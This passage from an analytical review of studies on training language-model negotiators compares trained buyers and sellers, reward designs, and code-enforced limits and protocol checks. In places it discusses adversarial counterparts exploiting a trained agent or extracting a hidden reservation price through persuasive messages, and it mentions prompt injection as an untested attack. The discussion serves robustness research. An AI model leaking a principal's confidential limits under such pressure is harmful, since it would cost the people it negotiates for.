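Some of the paper's figures conflict, though the trained buyer leads in every version. The main table lists GPT-5.4's rewards as 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one, while the appendix, whose figures are used here, lists 0.227 and 0.026. According to the text, the trained buyer also "more than doubles" the best untrained model's share of the surplus against the begging seller, but the paper's figures are 0.699 for the trained buyer and 0.419 for the untrained model.

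Most of that lead has little to do with resisting emotional pressure. GPT-5.4 scored less than the trained buyer because it bargained worse against every seller. Begging lowered GPT-5.4's reward by only 0.02, but it lowered the trained buyer's by 0.07, and the trained buyer also closed fewer deals. Stubbornness was much more effective than begging or insults. The trained buyer still did better than the other buyers against the unyielding seller, but it failed to reach a deal in 60% of those negotiations.

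The three hostile sellers were also the same Qwen3 model the buyer had practised against, behaving differently. None of them looked for a weakness in the trained buyer, remembered earlier negotiations or tried prompt injection. A seller with knowledge of this buyer might, for example, name a minimum price well above $30 in its first reply and see whether the buyer raised its offer to match.

### A seller trained against the trained buyer

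Some of the same researchers later ran something close to the missing test, though for a different purpose. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller against frozen copies of the buyer from the earlier study. The seller bargained privately with three buyers and could send only seven messages in total, so it had to find the buyer with the largest budget. For a deal, its reward was its profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price. It received 0 for no deal and −1 for offering to sell below cost.

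The trained buyers were difficult opponents for sellers that had not trained against them. GPT-5.1 earned an average reward of 0.123 as the seller, and the untrained Qwen3 model earned −0.151. The seller that had trained against these buyers earned 0.580. In one published negotiation, it answered every offer with the full list price until a buyer with a budget of $38.37 agreed to pay $32.50 for an item that cost the seller $18.75. That buyer kept 30% of the available gain, compared with 79% for the cologne buyer.

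This suggests that a counterpart can learn to exploit the trained buyer by practising against it. The measurement is imperfect because the seller could choose among three buyers, code fixed the buyers' opening offers at 25% to 30% of the list price, and the study doesn't report the buyers' own results. But the result fits the cycle between hardliners and adaptive agents in the early ANAC competitions. Training makes a model perform better against its practice partners, and someone else can then train a counterpart to perform better against the new model.

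### How training carries over to new counterparts

Two other projects trained negotiators against stronger partners. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to bargain over a price as either buyer or seller. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten issues.

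| Study | Trained agent | Counterparts in training | New counterparts | Result against the new counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, one seller | Buyer, 30B | Untrained Qwen3, 30B | GPT-5.4 | Reward of 0.408, the highest of seven buyers |
| Liu and colleagues, several buyers | Seller, 30B | One trained buyer | Versions of that buyer from the same training run | Reward of 0.540, the highest of 13 sellers |
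| Bergemann and colleagues | Both roles, 8B and 14B | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | Little better than before training |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Seller, 2.3B to 31B | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra | Up to 0.09 better than before training |

The multi-buyer result is less impressive than it looks. The "new" buyers came from just before, during and just after the point in training that supplied the practice partner. Liu and colleagues also changed the budgets, raised the number of buyers to five and let them choose their own opening offers. The richest buyer then made the highest opening offer 64% of the time, which made the task easier for the other sellers. GPT-5.1's reward rose from 0.123 to 0.400, while the trained seller's fell slightly.

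Bergemann and colleagues first trained models to imitate negotiations that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, but this second stage undid most of the gains from the first.

| Measure | Counterpart | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of the surplus in its deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
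| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's agreement rate when a good deal was possible | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| 8B seller's rate of losing deals when no good deal was possible | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal below the seller's own limit. A model lost nothing by accepting a bad deal and could earn more only by closing deals. This explains the losing deals well, since the −1 penalty in the cologne study discouraged such deals. It explains the lost surplus less well, because the cologne buyer also got nothing for walking away, yet it learned to hold out. Another likely reason is that up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points were for correct formatting and consistent offers rather than a good price.

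Tabacof and Joglekar's reward could train sellers to give in to a hostile counterpart. Their sellers received between 0 and 1 for a deal and −0.3 for no deal, so even the worst possible contract scored higher than walking away. A seller that fully learned to prefer any deal to none would eventually accept whatever a hardline buyer demanded. The experiment could not show how far the sellers had learned this, because the test buyers were ordinary prompted models.

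In the same study, one version of the smallest seller, trained at a much higher learning rate, improved on average, but mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same model family as its practice partners. The sellers also gained less in a used-car sale they had not practised, where only two of eight gains were clearly above zero. Similarly, in the freight market, a program trained without rivals lost most of its customers once rivals were competing for scarce business.

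### Blocking offers below the limit

Instructions alone become less reliable under pressure. Bergemann and colleagues also had five frontier models from 2025 negotiate with one another, and instructed each model never to make a deal at a loss and to check its utility before every decision. When no price could satisfy both sides, GPT-4.1 as the seller still made a deal at a loss in 2.3% of negotiations on average, and in 11.5% against o3, the toughest buyer.

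Code can prevent this kind of error entirely, at least when the limit is a single price, by checking each offer or acceptance against the limit and blocking any that go beyond it. Liu and colleagues used such a check on the seller in the cologne study so that the buyer could not learn to exploit the seller's failure to account for its own costs. The buyer had no such check, only the penalty of −1.

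We can estimate from their results how much a check would have helped the buyer. The buyer lost 1 point for each over-budget offer. If code had blocked the offer and the talks had then failed, it would have scored 0.

| Seller | Untrained buyer's reward | Negotiations with an over-budget offer | Its reward with a code limit | Trained buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 10.4% | 0.12 | 0.766 |
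| Begging | −0.017 | 7.8% | 0.06 | 0.695 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 19.0% | 0.03 | 0.499 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 36.7% | 0.00 | 0.117 |

Against the unyielding seller, a budget limit enforced in code would have prevented almost all of the untrained buyer's losses, but it would not have produced any gains. Training did both, but the trained buyer still went over budget in 1.2% of its negotiations with that seller. A code limit would have caught those cases with almost no downside.

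### Poor deals within the limit

A budget check would have let the untrained buyer pay $56 for the cologne, because its budget was exactly $56. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues enforced reservation prices on every agent in their freight market, but the engine called R still averaged a loss as a carrier, even though all its prices were legal.

The check also covers only the terms that the code evaluates. Bergemann and colleagues required models to make binding offers through a separate command, so that a program did not have to infer from a message whether a price was a real offer. But the command also included a field for a side offer, and the utility formula counted only the price. A seller could therefore respect its minimum price while promising free extras that wiped out its profit, much as the MIT seller used a cushion to persuade a buyer to pay too much.

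Blocking an offer also does not stop a model from talking about its limit. Zhang and colleagues instructed the model in its prompt never to reveal its reservation price, but the number stayed in the model's context, where a persuasive message might extract it. A stricter version of the hybrid design that Pungas proposed would keep the number out of the model's context and let code choose the offers. This would have prevented the untrained buyer from announcing its $56 maximum.

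None of these studies measured how much this helps, and a counterpart can still learn from the offers. If the code follows a fixed schedule down to a fixed floor, as the machine's seller did, a buyer that has negotiated against the same code before can learn the floor even when it is hidden from the language model.

### Checking moves against a protocol

Code can also check whether a move follows the rules of the negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a program that inspects each message between two agents before it reaches the recipient. It sends back messages that break a rule, for example by moving the deadline or claiming more than the whole of an issue. It can also flag an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous offer. The listed bargaining rules don't include a check on the reservation value, although a developer could add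 one.

They tested it with two small Llama models, each negotiating with itself over 100 units of A and 100 units of B. One side valued A at two points per unit and B at one, and the other side the reverse. Giving each side all the units of the one it preferred would produce the maximum of 400 points in total, while splitting both A and B equally would produce 300, or 75% of the maximum. They ran 30 negotiations in each condition.

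| Model | Condition | Agreement rate | Average share of the maximum in deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| | Fixed format and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

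The checks made the 8B model's results more consistent, by more than chance would easily explain. Albayaydh and Zhao report this effect in both models, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be noise. The checks barely changed either model's average result, and the 8B model did little better than an equal split. The improvement in its agreement rate is also doubtful, because when the researchers read the three conversations recorded as failures, they found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed.

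Neither side was hostile, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against an attacker. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their program cannot detect manipulation in messages that follow the rules. Code also can't check every useful rule. In the freight market, code stopped carriers from raising a price they had already lowered. A similar rule would have blocked the bluff that exploited MiCRO, in which an agent proposed a fair deal and then returned to a greedier one. But when a negotiation covers several issues, code that doesn't know the agent's private utility function can't tell that the new offer is greedier.

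Rules can't make the two sides agree either, since two hardliners can follow every rule and still fail to reach a deal. Code can at least detect the deadlock. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026), fixed rules ended conversations with an adversarial gatekeeper once they stopped making progress, which limited their cost. A recovery step then turned all five deadlocks into meetings. Five cases is a very small sample, and a meeting is much easier to grant than a lower price. In a price negotiation, someone would still have to decide whether to concede more or walk away.
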